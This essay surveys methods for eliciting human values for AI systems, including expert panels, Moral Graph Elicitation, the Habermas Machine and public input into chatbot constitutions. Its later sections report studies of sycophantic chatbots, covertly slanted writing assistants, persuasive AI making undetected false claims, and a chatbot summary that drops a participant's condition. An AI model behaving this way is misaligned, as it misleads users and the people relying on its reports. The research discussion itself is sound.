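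In his later lecture, Singer describes a method that leaves more of the decision to Ruth. He often argues that people's beliefs are inconsistent. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they don't condemn people who fail to spend about the same amount to save a distant child's life. Singer acknowledges that this only gives people a choice, because they could become consistent by deciding that it is fine to let the child in the pond drown. Few will decide that, but the argument alone doesn't rule it out. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) similarly gives philosophers the role of helping people make more informed choices, while allowing that people may disagree about how much weight each theoretical drawback or benefit deserves. A philosopher who works this way tells Ruth what each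 position would commit her to and lets her choose.

### Testing the philosophers

Even this limited role requires philosophers to judge cases well, and researchers can test whether irrelevant details sway them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*) gave professional philosophers and two other groups pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected all three groups about equally.

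Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects for a larger experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. Participants read versions of the *trolley problem*, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In one version, the person turns the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one man. In another, they push a hiker in front of it. Among participants who saw the side track first, 24% rated the two actions as equally good or bad, compared with 45% of those who saw the push first. Many who had already condemned the push apparently felt they should judge the side track just as harshly.

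The order of the cases affected philosophers at least as much as it affected the other academics. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated their two cases equally in one order and 56% in the other. Among the other philosophers, the shares were 42% and 52%. The difference between these shifts could be due to chance.

The participants also answered versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, but only 32% did when they were described as lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects did no better than the rest. Half the participants were told to consider other ways of describing each case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took roughly twice as long as the others, but the order and wording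 affected them just as much.

The later experiment did not reproduce one finding from 2012. In the original study, the order of the dilemmas changed how many philosophers endorsed the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. The share was 62% with one order and 46% with the other, which suggested that philosophers were choosing principles to fit the verdicts they had just given. In the later experiment, the shares were 59% and 62%. However, only 66 of the philosophers were tested under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a proper comparison.

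*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) compared moral philosophers with laypeople rather than with other academics, and tested five kinds of framing. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make a noise that will divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Some participants read that the noise would result in the swimmers being saved, and others read that it would result in the fisherman being killed. The wording had a significant effect on the laypeople but not on the philosophers. In the disease problem, the wording affected both groups, but the philosophers less. Across all five scenarios, the effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but not significantly so.

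In the comments below their summary, Schwitzgebel asked whether they had corrected for multiple comparisons, which make it more likely that at least one result looks significant by chance. Wiegmann replied that they had not. With a correction, the philosophers' advantage would remain significant for the disease problem but not for the shark problem.

However, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found no such advantage on much the same disease problem. The comparison groups may explain the discrepancy. If higher education in any subject makes people slightly less sensitive to wording, philosophers will do better than the general public but no better than chemists. Differences in the samples or the texts could also explain it.

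These experiments test quick reactions to strange cases, which is a small part of what Singer had in mind. Even the participants who had to reflect typically spent about a minute and a half on their first trolley case, and nobody could look anything up or argue with a colleague. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence much better than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. So the philosopher on Ruth's panel may well be good at finding flaws in arguments. But Singer also listed removing bias among an expert's skills, and in these experiments even philosophers who had studied the bias failed to remove it.

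One commenter thought that intuitions about such cases only reveal people's commitments and aren't evidence of moral truth. Horvath replied that the biases would still matter, because they would often stop people from seeing what their commitments are. That is just as serious a problem for anyone trying to find out what people value.

### How a structured panel works

If individual experts are unreliable, a group may do better, provided its most outspoken member doesn't decide for everyone. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the *Delphi method* in the late 1940s and early 1950s to get such group judgements when forecasting social and technological change. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Organisers pick a group of experts,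 who answer a questionnaire anonymously and explain their answers. Each expert then sees how the others answered and can revise their own answers. This repeats until the answers stop changing, the group agrees, or it has completed a set number of rounds.

Anonymity in a Delphi panel protects a junior engineer from having to contradict a famous one, but she may still move towards the group's answer just because it is the group's. Separate panels could therefore drift towards different answers, like the markets in Tufano's vinegar experiment. If the panels are making a forecast, events eventually show which was closer. No later event will show which panel was right about whether a charge is fair, so agreement within a panel is weaker evidence on that kind of question.

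In the 1980s, RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) adapted Delphi for medicine. Clinical trials often don't cover the particular patient in front of a doctor, so the *RAND/UCLA appropriateness method* asks a panel to extrapolate. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, set out the steps:

1. Researchers review the evidence on a procedure and list the kinds of patients who might have it. The lists have ranged from about 200 to more than 3,000 scenarios.
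2. Each panellist, working alone, rates every scenario from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms), ignoring cost.
3. The panellists meet for a day or two with a moderator. Each has a sheet showing their own ratings and how everyone's ratings were spread. They discuss the disagreements, then rate each scenario again individually.
4. The researchers take the median, the middle rating. A median of 7 to 9 makes the procedure appropriate, 1 to 3 inappropriate and 4 to 6 uncertain. If the panel is split into camps or its ratings cover the whole scale, the scenario counts as uncertain whatever the median.

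Unlike some Delphi panels, this one doesn't aim for consensus. The second round is there to separate real disagreement from tiredness and misreading.

A Swiss panel used the method in 1995 to rate back surgery. One scenario described a severely disabled patient with a slipped disc and major muscle weakness, whose sciatica had lasted less than six weeks and who had already tried one non-surgical treatment. The nine panellists rated surgery 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The median was 7, so surgery counted as appropriate. If the three who gave 8 had given 5, the median would have been 6 and surgery would have counted as uncertain.

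Each of these ratings combines a forecast with a value judgment. A surgeon knows better than the patient how likely the operation is to relieve the pain or cause damage. But the rating also depends on how much risk the relief is worth, and a patient who dreads surgery might judge that differently. The scale gives no way to separate the surgeon's knowledge from the surgeon's priorities.

### When experts agree because they trained together

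Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, ran three nine-member panels in parallel on each of two procedures to test whether different panels would reach the same verdicts. Fitch and colleagues report that the panels agreed well about when surgery to restore blood flow to the heart was appropriate and extremely well about when it was necessary, but that agreement on hysterectomy was less than adequate. They suspect this is because the evidence was much stronger for the heart procedures. Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) called the method's reliability acceptable in the title of a later review, though Shekelle was a co-author.

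If panels agree less when they have less evidence to extrapolate from, that is discouraging for questions of value, which evidence can only partly settle.

Shekelle and colleagues also drew all their panellists from experts nominated by medical specialty societies, and assigned them to panels at random. Their study therefore shows how much the results depend on which nominees are assigned to a panel, but not how a different list of nominees would change them. Other studies suggest that the list matters a great deal. Single-specialty panels rate more scenarios as appropriate than mixed panels do. Within mixed panels, doctors who perform the procedure give the highest ratings, followed by doctors in related specialties and then primary care doctors.

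Surgeons may rate surgery highly because they know best how well it works. They may also do so because their training taught them to operate, because operating is their living, or because unhappy patients go back to their family doctor. Their agreement with one another can't show which explanation is right. Suppose every surgeon's rating is too high by the same amount *b*, and each also makes individual errors with a standard deviation of *s*. If the individual errors are independent, the average of *n* surgeons has an expected squared error of

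*b*² + *s*² / *n*.

With *b* and *s* both at 1.5 points, the typical error (the square root of this) is 2.1 points for one surgeon and 1.6 for nine, and it stays above 1.5 however many surgeons join. Repeating the panel with other surgeons would show the size of *s* but not of *b*. Moral philosophers who read the same books in graduate school could share a bias in the same way, and nobody has an independent way to measure it.

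### Clinicians and advisers at AI companies

AI developers have begun to use expert raters for sensitive subjects. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that more than 170 clinicians had helped it improve replies to users in distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies, and clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

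How good that agreement is depends on how many replies the clinicians approved. If each approved half, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and their agreement, corrected for chance with the formula from the kidney studies, would be 0.42 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. If each approved 80%, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and the corrected figure would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

Some of the disagreement is probably about facts, such as whether mentioning a helpline makes a suicidal person more likely to call one. Some may be about values, such as how far a chatbot should respect a user's wish not to hear about helplines again. More research could settle only the factual disagreements, and a developer who records only "desirable" or "undesirable" can't tell which ones those are.

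Companies also consult experts on broader principles. Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts while writing the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, and that it will probably consult people in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on later versions. OpenAI set up an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, and said it remained responsible for its own decisions. Ars Technica pointed out that the council had no suicide prevention expert.

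### Who chooses the panel, and does it decide?

A more varied panel could have exposed the surgeons' shared bias, and cultural diversity can expose assumptions that everyone from one background shares. It also brings in people like the imam, who know things about a community that outsiders would miss. But twelve philosophers from twelve countries may have had much the same education, and demographic quotas did little to balance assembly members' concern about the climate. Organisers need to ask which differences would change the answer and look for people who differ in those ways.

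A diverse panel reveals disagreement but doesn't show how to resolve it. If five of nine panellists strongly favour the charge and four strongly oppose it, a majority vote supports the charge, but replacing one supporter with an opponent reverses the result. The appropriateness method would classify both results as uncertain. This is a more honest description of the split and makes it harder to get a particular verdict by choosing the ninth member, but the council still has to decide on the charge.

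Delphi organisers usually choose their own panellists, and AI companies choose their own advisers. For medical panels, specialty societies often nominate the members, which takes some of the choice away from the researchers but gives it to a profession with its own interests. Ruth's council could let the people affected, including the cleaners and the families who live beside the main road, nominate some members. It could also ask a second body to choose a separate panel, then compare the two panels' reports.

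Even in medicine, where experts have far more evidence, Fitch and colleagues warn that deciding on an operation solely from a panel's rating would be wrong and sometimes harmful. They treat the rating as a starting point for discussion between doctor and patient. The council could reasonably accept the engineer's forecast unless another engineer found a mistake in it. It should have to answer the philosopher's objections, but not to adopt his conclusion. The imam can report what an exemption would mean to his congregation, but he can't consent to the charge for them.

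A council can easily ignore a panel that only advises. It could publish the panel's advice before it votes, along with the names of the people who chose the panel, and then explain in writing any departure from that advice. Otherwise residents can't tell whether the council listened to its experts, overruled them, or picked experts who already agreed with it.

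## What procedures have been built to elicit values for AI systems?

When a developer asks Ruth to choose between two chatbot replies, she can't give her reasons, hear an objection or suggest a third reply. Researchers and AI companies have built procedures that let people do some of these things. In one, a chatbot interviews people about what matters to them. In another, an AI mediator drafts statements that a group can agree on. Two companies have also used public votes or rankings to write or revise the rules their chatbots follow.

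### From an interview to a graph of values

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposed a procedure called *Moral Graph Elicitation*. It defines a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. For example, someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects what she values.

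They tried the procedure with 500 Americans, a representative sample by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three deliberately divisive requests to ChatGPT. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021. The procedure then has five steps:

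1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider when it replies. If the participant answers with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot may ask what good thing the rule protects, when she has lived by it herself, or whom she admires for living by it.
2. The chatbot turns her answers into a *values card*, which has a title and a short list of things to pay attention to. She can ask for changes.
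3. A language model checks whether someone else has already produced a card with the same meaning. If so, the participant sees that card and says how well it represents her.
4. A language model writes short stories in which a person moves from one card's value to another's. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser, in the sense that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else.
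5. If most participants say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the context in which it applies.

The result was a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants took a median of 15 minutes.

To find the winning values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages by the links between them. A value scores more if it beats other high-scoring values. In the homework case, participants judged igniting curiosity wiser than instilling discipline as a way to motivate a child. They saw no better option between igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Suppose they had also judged discipline wiser than two further values, which are invented here. In a simplified version of PageRank, each value starts with 1 point and passes 85% of its score along its arrow:

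| Value | Judged wiser than | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting parents (invented) | – | 1 |
| Finishing what one starts (invented) | – | 1 |
| Healthy family environment | – | 1 |
| Instilling discipline | Both invented values | 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 1) = 2.7 |
| Igniting curiosity | Instilling discipline | 1 + 0.85 × 2.7 ≈ 3.3 |

Curiosity beat only discipline, but it wins because discipline beat the other two values. Counting indirect wins lets a value rise even if few people compared it directly. It also assumes that curiosity is wiser than respecting parents, although nobody compared them. The circular preferences among three flats showed that such a chain can fail. Klingefjord and colleagues found some evidence that the assumption holds for one further step and say that it needs more research. Their graph contained one small circle, whose arrows they ignored.

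The family environment ties for last place although nobody judged it less wise than any other value. The score can't distinguish a value that lost its comparisons from one that participants thought they couldn't compare.

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly on the graph. On every question about legitimacy, participants rated the process higher than two other samples rated a more ordinary online vote on statements.

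The interview does collect information that chatbot raters' clicks do not. A card records what someone cares about, and an arrow records where it applies. The interview can also draw out more than slogans. One participant began by saying that abortion was murder and ended with a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their own faith. But she said repeatedly that this should apply only to Christians, and the chatbot submitted the card without that condition.

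Approval is weak evidence that the cards are accurate, since many people in the choice blindness experiments also defended opinions they had never expressed. Each card comes from one short conversation, so we don't know whether the participant would produce the same card a month later or use it to make choices. The arrows may reflect how persuasive the stories were, since GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Researchers could measure how much the arrows depend on the writing by showing other participants equally persuasive stories in the opposite direction.

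Klingefjord and colleagues also claim that the graph can be used to identify expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. They cite "Informed Autonomy", the most common value among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This evidence covers one value in one scenario, and the value came up in only 22% of 60 conversations, or about 13. The most common answer among people who have faced the decision also isn't necessarily the wisest, though they probably know things that others miss. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for later work.

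### From five opinions to one statement

Unlike Moral Graph Elicitation, which is used to find the wisest value, the *Habermas Machine* is used to find wording that a whole group will accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. They tested it on British policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, rather than on rules for AI.

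Suppose Ruth and four neighbours use it to discuss the charge for driving into the city centre. Each of them spends five minutes writing a private paragraph. A language model reads all five and writes perhaps 32 candidate statements for the group. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the statements. The system then runs a simulated election with the five predicted rankings, using a voting rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

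The neighbours rank the leading statements themselves, then criticise the winner. Ruth might write that it ignores the night cleaners. The system uses the criticisms to write new statements, which the neighbours rank before choosing between the best original statement and the best revision. Each question takes about 15 minutes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Bridgers co-wrote, reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

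To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging about 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing fairly or including the minority's view.

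This is a modest advantage over amateurs. Professional mediators might have done better, and the human mediators had no chance to revise their statements after hearing criticism. That matters because people in three other sets of groups preferred the machine's revised statement to its initial one 64% to 68% of the time. People may like something more after working on it, so the researchers also compared revisions that used the criticisms with new statements that ignored them. Groups ranked the revisions higher.

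The revisions also gave the minority more weight than its numbers. Tessler and colleagues used software that turns text into numbers to place each opinion and each statement on a line between the two sides. They then estimated the weight *w* that best fitted

position of statement = (1 − *w*) × majority's position + *w* × minority's position.

The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, exactly in proportion to its size, and 0.36 in the revisions. If the majority's position were 10 and the minority's were 0, the first statement would be at 7.1 and the revision at 6.4. The researchers suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, so the minority criticises it and the revision moves towards the minority's position.

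People's own opinions tended to move the other way, toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. Groups also became less divided, and in one set the unanimous share rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. When a human mediator's statement won, groups seemed to converge about as much as they did with the machine, so a good joint statement may produce the convergence, whoever writes it.

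The procedure deals with several weaknesses of a survey. Ruth answers in her own words instead of ticking a box, and she can object to how the machine has interpreted her answer. Nobody can talk over her because everyone writes in private. But Tessler and colleagues accept that people lose gestures, tone of voice and the chance to get to know each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen this human side of deliberation.

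A statement that everyone endorses can still reveal little about what any of them values. The machine learned to maximise approval, and a statement can win approval by being vague or by describing a disagreement fairly. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because they think it came from a fair process. But in two-thirds of discussions, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have admired the longer, more polished text.

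The machine doesn't check facts either. If all five neighbours wrongly believe that the charge would apply to bicycles, their statement may include that error. Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, but left out the expert testimony that such assemblies normally include. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Without experts, any improvement in participants' answers had to come from what they already knew.

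### From public input to a chatbot's rules

Some developers train their models on a written list of principles, called a *constitution*. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, a language model compares replies according to the principles, and its comparisons replace many that human raters would otherwise make for training. So whoever writes the principles has a lot of influence. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked the public to write them (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

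The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, including one that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and one that it should protect free speech. Participants added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They cut a rule that the AI should report illegal activity because the chatbot had no means of doing so.

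Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of the first group likely to agree with it multiplied by the share of the second. Suppose the first group contains 80% of the participants:

- If 97% of the first group and 60% of the second agree, 89.6% of all participants agree, but the score is 0.97 × 0.60 ≈ 0.58.
- If 86% of each group agree, 86% of all participants agree, and the score is 0.86 × 0.86 ≈ 0.74.

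Only the second statement would have entered the constitution, because the cut-off was 0.723. This protects a minority from rules it dislikes, as long as the minority shows up as a group in the votes.

The researchers based the cut-off on Anthropic's existing constitution, which contained 95 distinct ideas, and went down the public's list until they also had 95. They wanted a fair comparison between the two constitutions and feared that training might fail if the new one had a very different length. These reasons are sensible, but they mean that the public ranked the rules without deciding how many would be included.

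Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution. The public's model showed less social bias than the other on all nine dimensions they tested, such as age and religion, and did equally well on language, mathematics, and tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question positively where a chatbot might otherwise refuse. However, the researchers say they had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution. They could have learned more by showing participants unlabelled replies from both models and asking which followed the rules they had voted for.

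Klingefjord and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, complain that the vote favours empty statements such as "The AI should always do the right thing." Ruth and a neighbour with opposing views could both vote for that. The scoring makes the problem worse, since a vague statement is more likely than a specific one to please both groups. People also voted on each statement separately, so they never had to say which rule should take priority when two conflict.

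OpenAI, which publishes a Model Spec describing how its models should behave, avoided some of this vagueness by asking people about examples. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible replies to each request and explained their ranking. Participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

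The researchers then had a language model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. If the 80% refers to which of two replies is better, chance would give 50%, and agreement corrected for chance is 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

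That figure may be weaker evidence about the Model Spec than it seems. As OpenAI points out, the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences. It might have agreed with people nearly as often without seeing the Model Spec. The researchers could test this by leaving the document out.

OpenAI tried two methods for turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI did not take the proposed wording back to the participants in either method.

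Ranking replies gives people something concrete to react to, and their written reasons help explain the rankings. But OpenAI chose the requests and replies, and participants judged each case on its own. Someone who approved of an explicit story, for example, did not have to think about children who might use the same chatbot. The answers are still stated preferences from one sitting, and OpenAI says better methods would give people more context and time to deliberate.

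### Who decides what happens to the answers?

At both companies, employees decided what to do with the results. Anthropic and its partner used the public's constitution to train a model for research. OpenAI reviewed its proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, other planned changes and practical limits. It adopted some, put off others and set others aside.

A company can have good reasons to overrule the public. One of OpenAI's concerns was that a permissive rule might enable large-scale political manipulation, which people can't see when they judge replies one at a time. But OpenAI also said that a change was less likely to be adopted if the rule ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of authority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override all the others.

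How to combine people's answers is a less visible decision. Tessler and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that an earlier version of the Habermas Machine could count everyone equally or consider only the person who disliked a statement most. They see this as an advantage because an organiser can openly adjust the rule to protect minorities. The organiser can also use the rule to change the outcome without changing anyone's answer.

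OpenAI's later article, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, says the company is still investing in collective alignment. Frazier (2026) argues in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that no formal democratic oversight shaped the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models or its equivalents at other companies, and he wants to give the public actual authority. He proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, serving two years after three months of briefings on AI. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by companies, research organisations and public petitions with at least 100,000 signatures. An AI company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

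Frazier's council would have power that the people in the other procedures lacked, but its choices would be limited to finished documents that others had submitted. Experts from government and industry would write its training materials, and a federal body would screen the submissions. Frazier presents the proposal as a sketch to start a discussion, and it has produced no results to compare with those of the other procedures.

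### Bridgers's plan for writing a constitution

In her exchange with Steiner, Bridgers outlined a way to write a constitution that would combine several of these ideas. Carefully selected and trained people would first discuss a series of questions. An AI would turn their answers into a draft constitution and show how an AI that followed it would act in various situations. The people would criticise the draft, and the AI would revise it and point out criticisms that conflicted with each other or with what people had said earlier.

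Suppose Ruth joins a group writing rules for the council's travel chatbot. The group says the chatbot should respect adults' choices and protect people from serious harm. An AI drafts a rule that the chatbot should help with any journey unless someone could get badly hurt. It then shows the group a case in which a cyclist without lights asks for the quickest way home at night, and the chatbot refuses to answer. Ruth objects that the cyclist is risking only his own safety.

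Her objection reveals an exception nobody had mentioned, and the AI adds it. But the AI also reminds the group that they had wanted the chatbot to talk a drunk man out of cycling home, although he too would mainly be endangering himself. Ruth and the others have to find a difference between the two cases or change their minds about one of them.

Researchers have tested some of these steps separately. Meta's deliberative poll tested the discussion step, but its participants were ordinary members of the public and didn't write rules. The best evidence for having an AI draft and revise a text comes from the Habermas Machine, where people preferred revisions that used their criticisms. But each of those texts was a short statement on one question. A constitution has many rules that can conflict, and an AI that revises one rule to satisfy Ruth could upset a compromise in another.

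Less evidence supports showing people the consequences of their rules. OpenAI's participants saw concrete replies, but not ones based on rules they had written, and they never saw the effects of the revised Model Spec. Klingefjord and colleagues published a sample conversation guided by the values that won in their process, but a researcher played the user. An experiment could ask people to write rules, show only half the people the results, and compare how much the two groups revised their rules. If people often withdrew a rule after seeing it applied, that would be a strong argument against collecting principles by vote alone.

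None of the four procedures tests whether an AI can usefully point out people's inconsistencies. The closest evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, where a money pump led three of five men to change an answer. This suggests that many people in Bridgers's group would respond to a contradiction, but not that they would change the answer that was mistaken. After the AI's reminder, Ruth could become consistent either by letting the drunk man ride home or by refusing the cyclist without lights. The AI would also choose which contradictions to mention and how to describe them, so researchers would need to run the procedure several times with different reminders to see whether similar groups still wrote similar rules.

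## Can AI help people work out their values without shaping the result?

Suppose the council wants every resident to have a proper conversation about the charge for driving into the city centre, but it can't afford thousands of interviewers, so it uses a chatbot. The chatbot asks Ruth what matters to her about travel, helps her put it into words, answers her questions about the charge and sends the council a summary. The council then records that Ruth supports the charge and cares most about clean air. The chatbot could have affected that result at every stage, even if nobody meant it to.

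Chatbots seem able to carry out such interviews. *AInterviewer* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to text interviews about how university students look for help, with either a trained human interviewer or a chatbot. Human interviewers got slightly more specific answers, but the difference could be due to chance. The chatbot collected more text overall because it wrote its questions much faster. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), chatbots asked more than twice as many questions per minute as human interviewers. A fast interviewer can get more detail from Ruth, but it also has more opportunities to influence her.

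### Choosing the questions and suggesting the words

The council can check a printed form before sending it out, but it can't check every question a chatbot will ask, because the chatbot writes each one after reading the last answer. *SparkMe* (2026), which presents another AI interviewer, includes a test for leading questions, defined as those that introduce new content, presuppose something or evaluate what the person has said. If Ruth has talked only about her journey, "How worried are you about the fumes outside the school?" introduces the school and presupposes that she is worried.

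A chatbot can steer Ruth without asking leading questions. If she mentions fumes, her daughter's bedtime and the price of petrol, and the chatbot follows up only on the fumes, none of its questions will be leading, because she raised the subject herself. But she will have spent ten minutes thinking about air pollution. A chatbot that never introduced anything new would not be neutral either, because Ruth might then support the charge without considering the cleaners who drive in at night.

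When Ruth starts typing, the chatbot may offer to finish her sentences. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of such suggestions by asking 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a writing assistant secretly instructed to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that it is good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

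Convenience explains part of the effect on the posts, since it was largest among people who wrote quickly. But the assistants also influenced people who spent four to six minutes writing, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help. Few participants noticed the slant. Even among those whose opinion the assistant opposed, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

The researchers deliberately made the slant strong and chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views. But *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same kind of shift in two further experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). The suggestions also moved people more than ready-made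 arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. That fits the experiments with swapped opinions, where people shifted further if they had argued for the reversed answer.

An assistant can also influence people without favouring either side. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) had 711 people discuss politics in small groups they were free to leave. When an AI assistant suggested messages based only on the user's own position, the groups stayed about as divided by opinion as before. When the suggestions were also based on the rest of the group's views, conversations became more positive and the groups became more mixed, although many people used few or none of the suggestions.

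### Supplying facts and agreeing

Ruth now asks the chatbot how much good the charge would do, and it has to choose which facts to give her and how many. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. People rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had picked the issues and been paid to research them for about eight hours. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

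This advantage seems to come from how much information the AI provides. When the researchers limited the AI's messages to the length and speed of the debaters', it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limits also cut the average number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted how far people moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at spotting false claims. Their sense that their partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

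These systems had instructions to persuade, which the council's chatbot would not have. But if it answers Ruth's question with thirty facts about asthma, it may still change her view a lot, and she probably won't notice if some of the facts are wrong. The council could reduce this risk by having both sides agree on a short list of facts and restricting the chatbot to it.

The chatbot may also just agree with her. Researchers use *sycophancy* for several kinds of flattery, from accepting a user's false claims to supporting her politics. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments on quarrels, involving 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where most outside judges thought they were in the wrong, then read an AI's reply. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both,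 people whose AI took their side rated themselves as more in the right than people whose AI did not.

Agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models an AI that picks examples to fit what the user already suspects. Suppose Ruth suspects that most drivers who would pay the charge could take a bus instead. To keep the arithmetic simple, she considers only two possibilities, that 90% of them could or that 50% could, and thinks these equally likely. The truth is 50%. She asks for ten examples of real drivers. If the chatbot gives her a fair sample, about five will have a bus, and she will become more than 99% sure that the figure is 50%. If it picks examples to match her suspicion, nine will have a bus, and the odds in favour of 90% will be

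(0.9 / 0.5)⁹ × (0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 40.

She will then be about 98% sure of the wrong answer. All ten drivers could be real, and her only mistake would be assuming the chatbot had chosen them fairly.

If Ruth had no settled view of the charge before the interview and the chatbot agreed with her first thought, the council would therefore receive a firm opinion. A chatbot that argued with her would not obviously fix this. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) allows that challenging users may have effects of its own, so it compares flattering chatbots with both challenging ones and neutral ones, which present several perspectives without taking a side.

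### Writing the summary

Ruth told the chatbot that she could put up with the charge if the council first improved the night buses. In the summary, she supports the charge for the sake of clean air and would welcome better buses, which are no longer a condition of her support.

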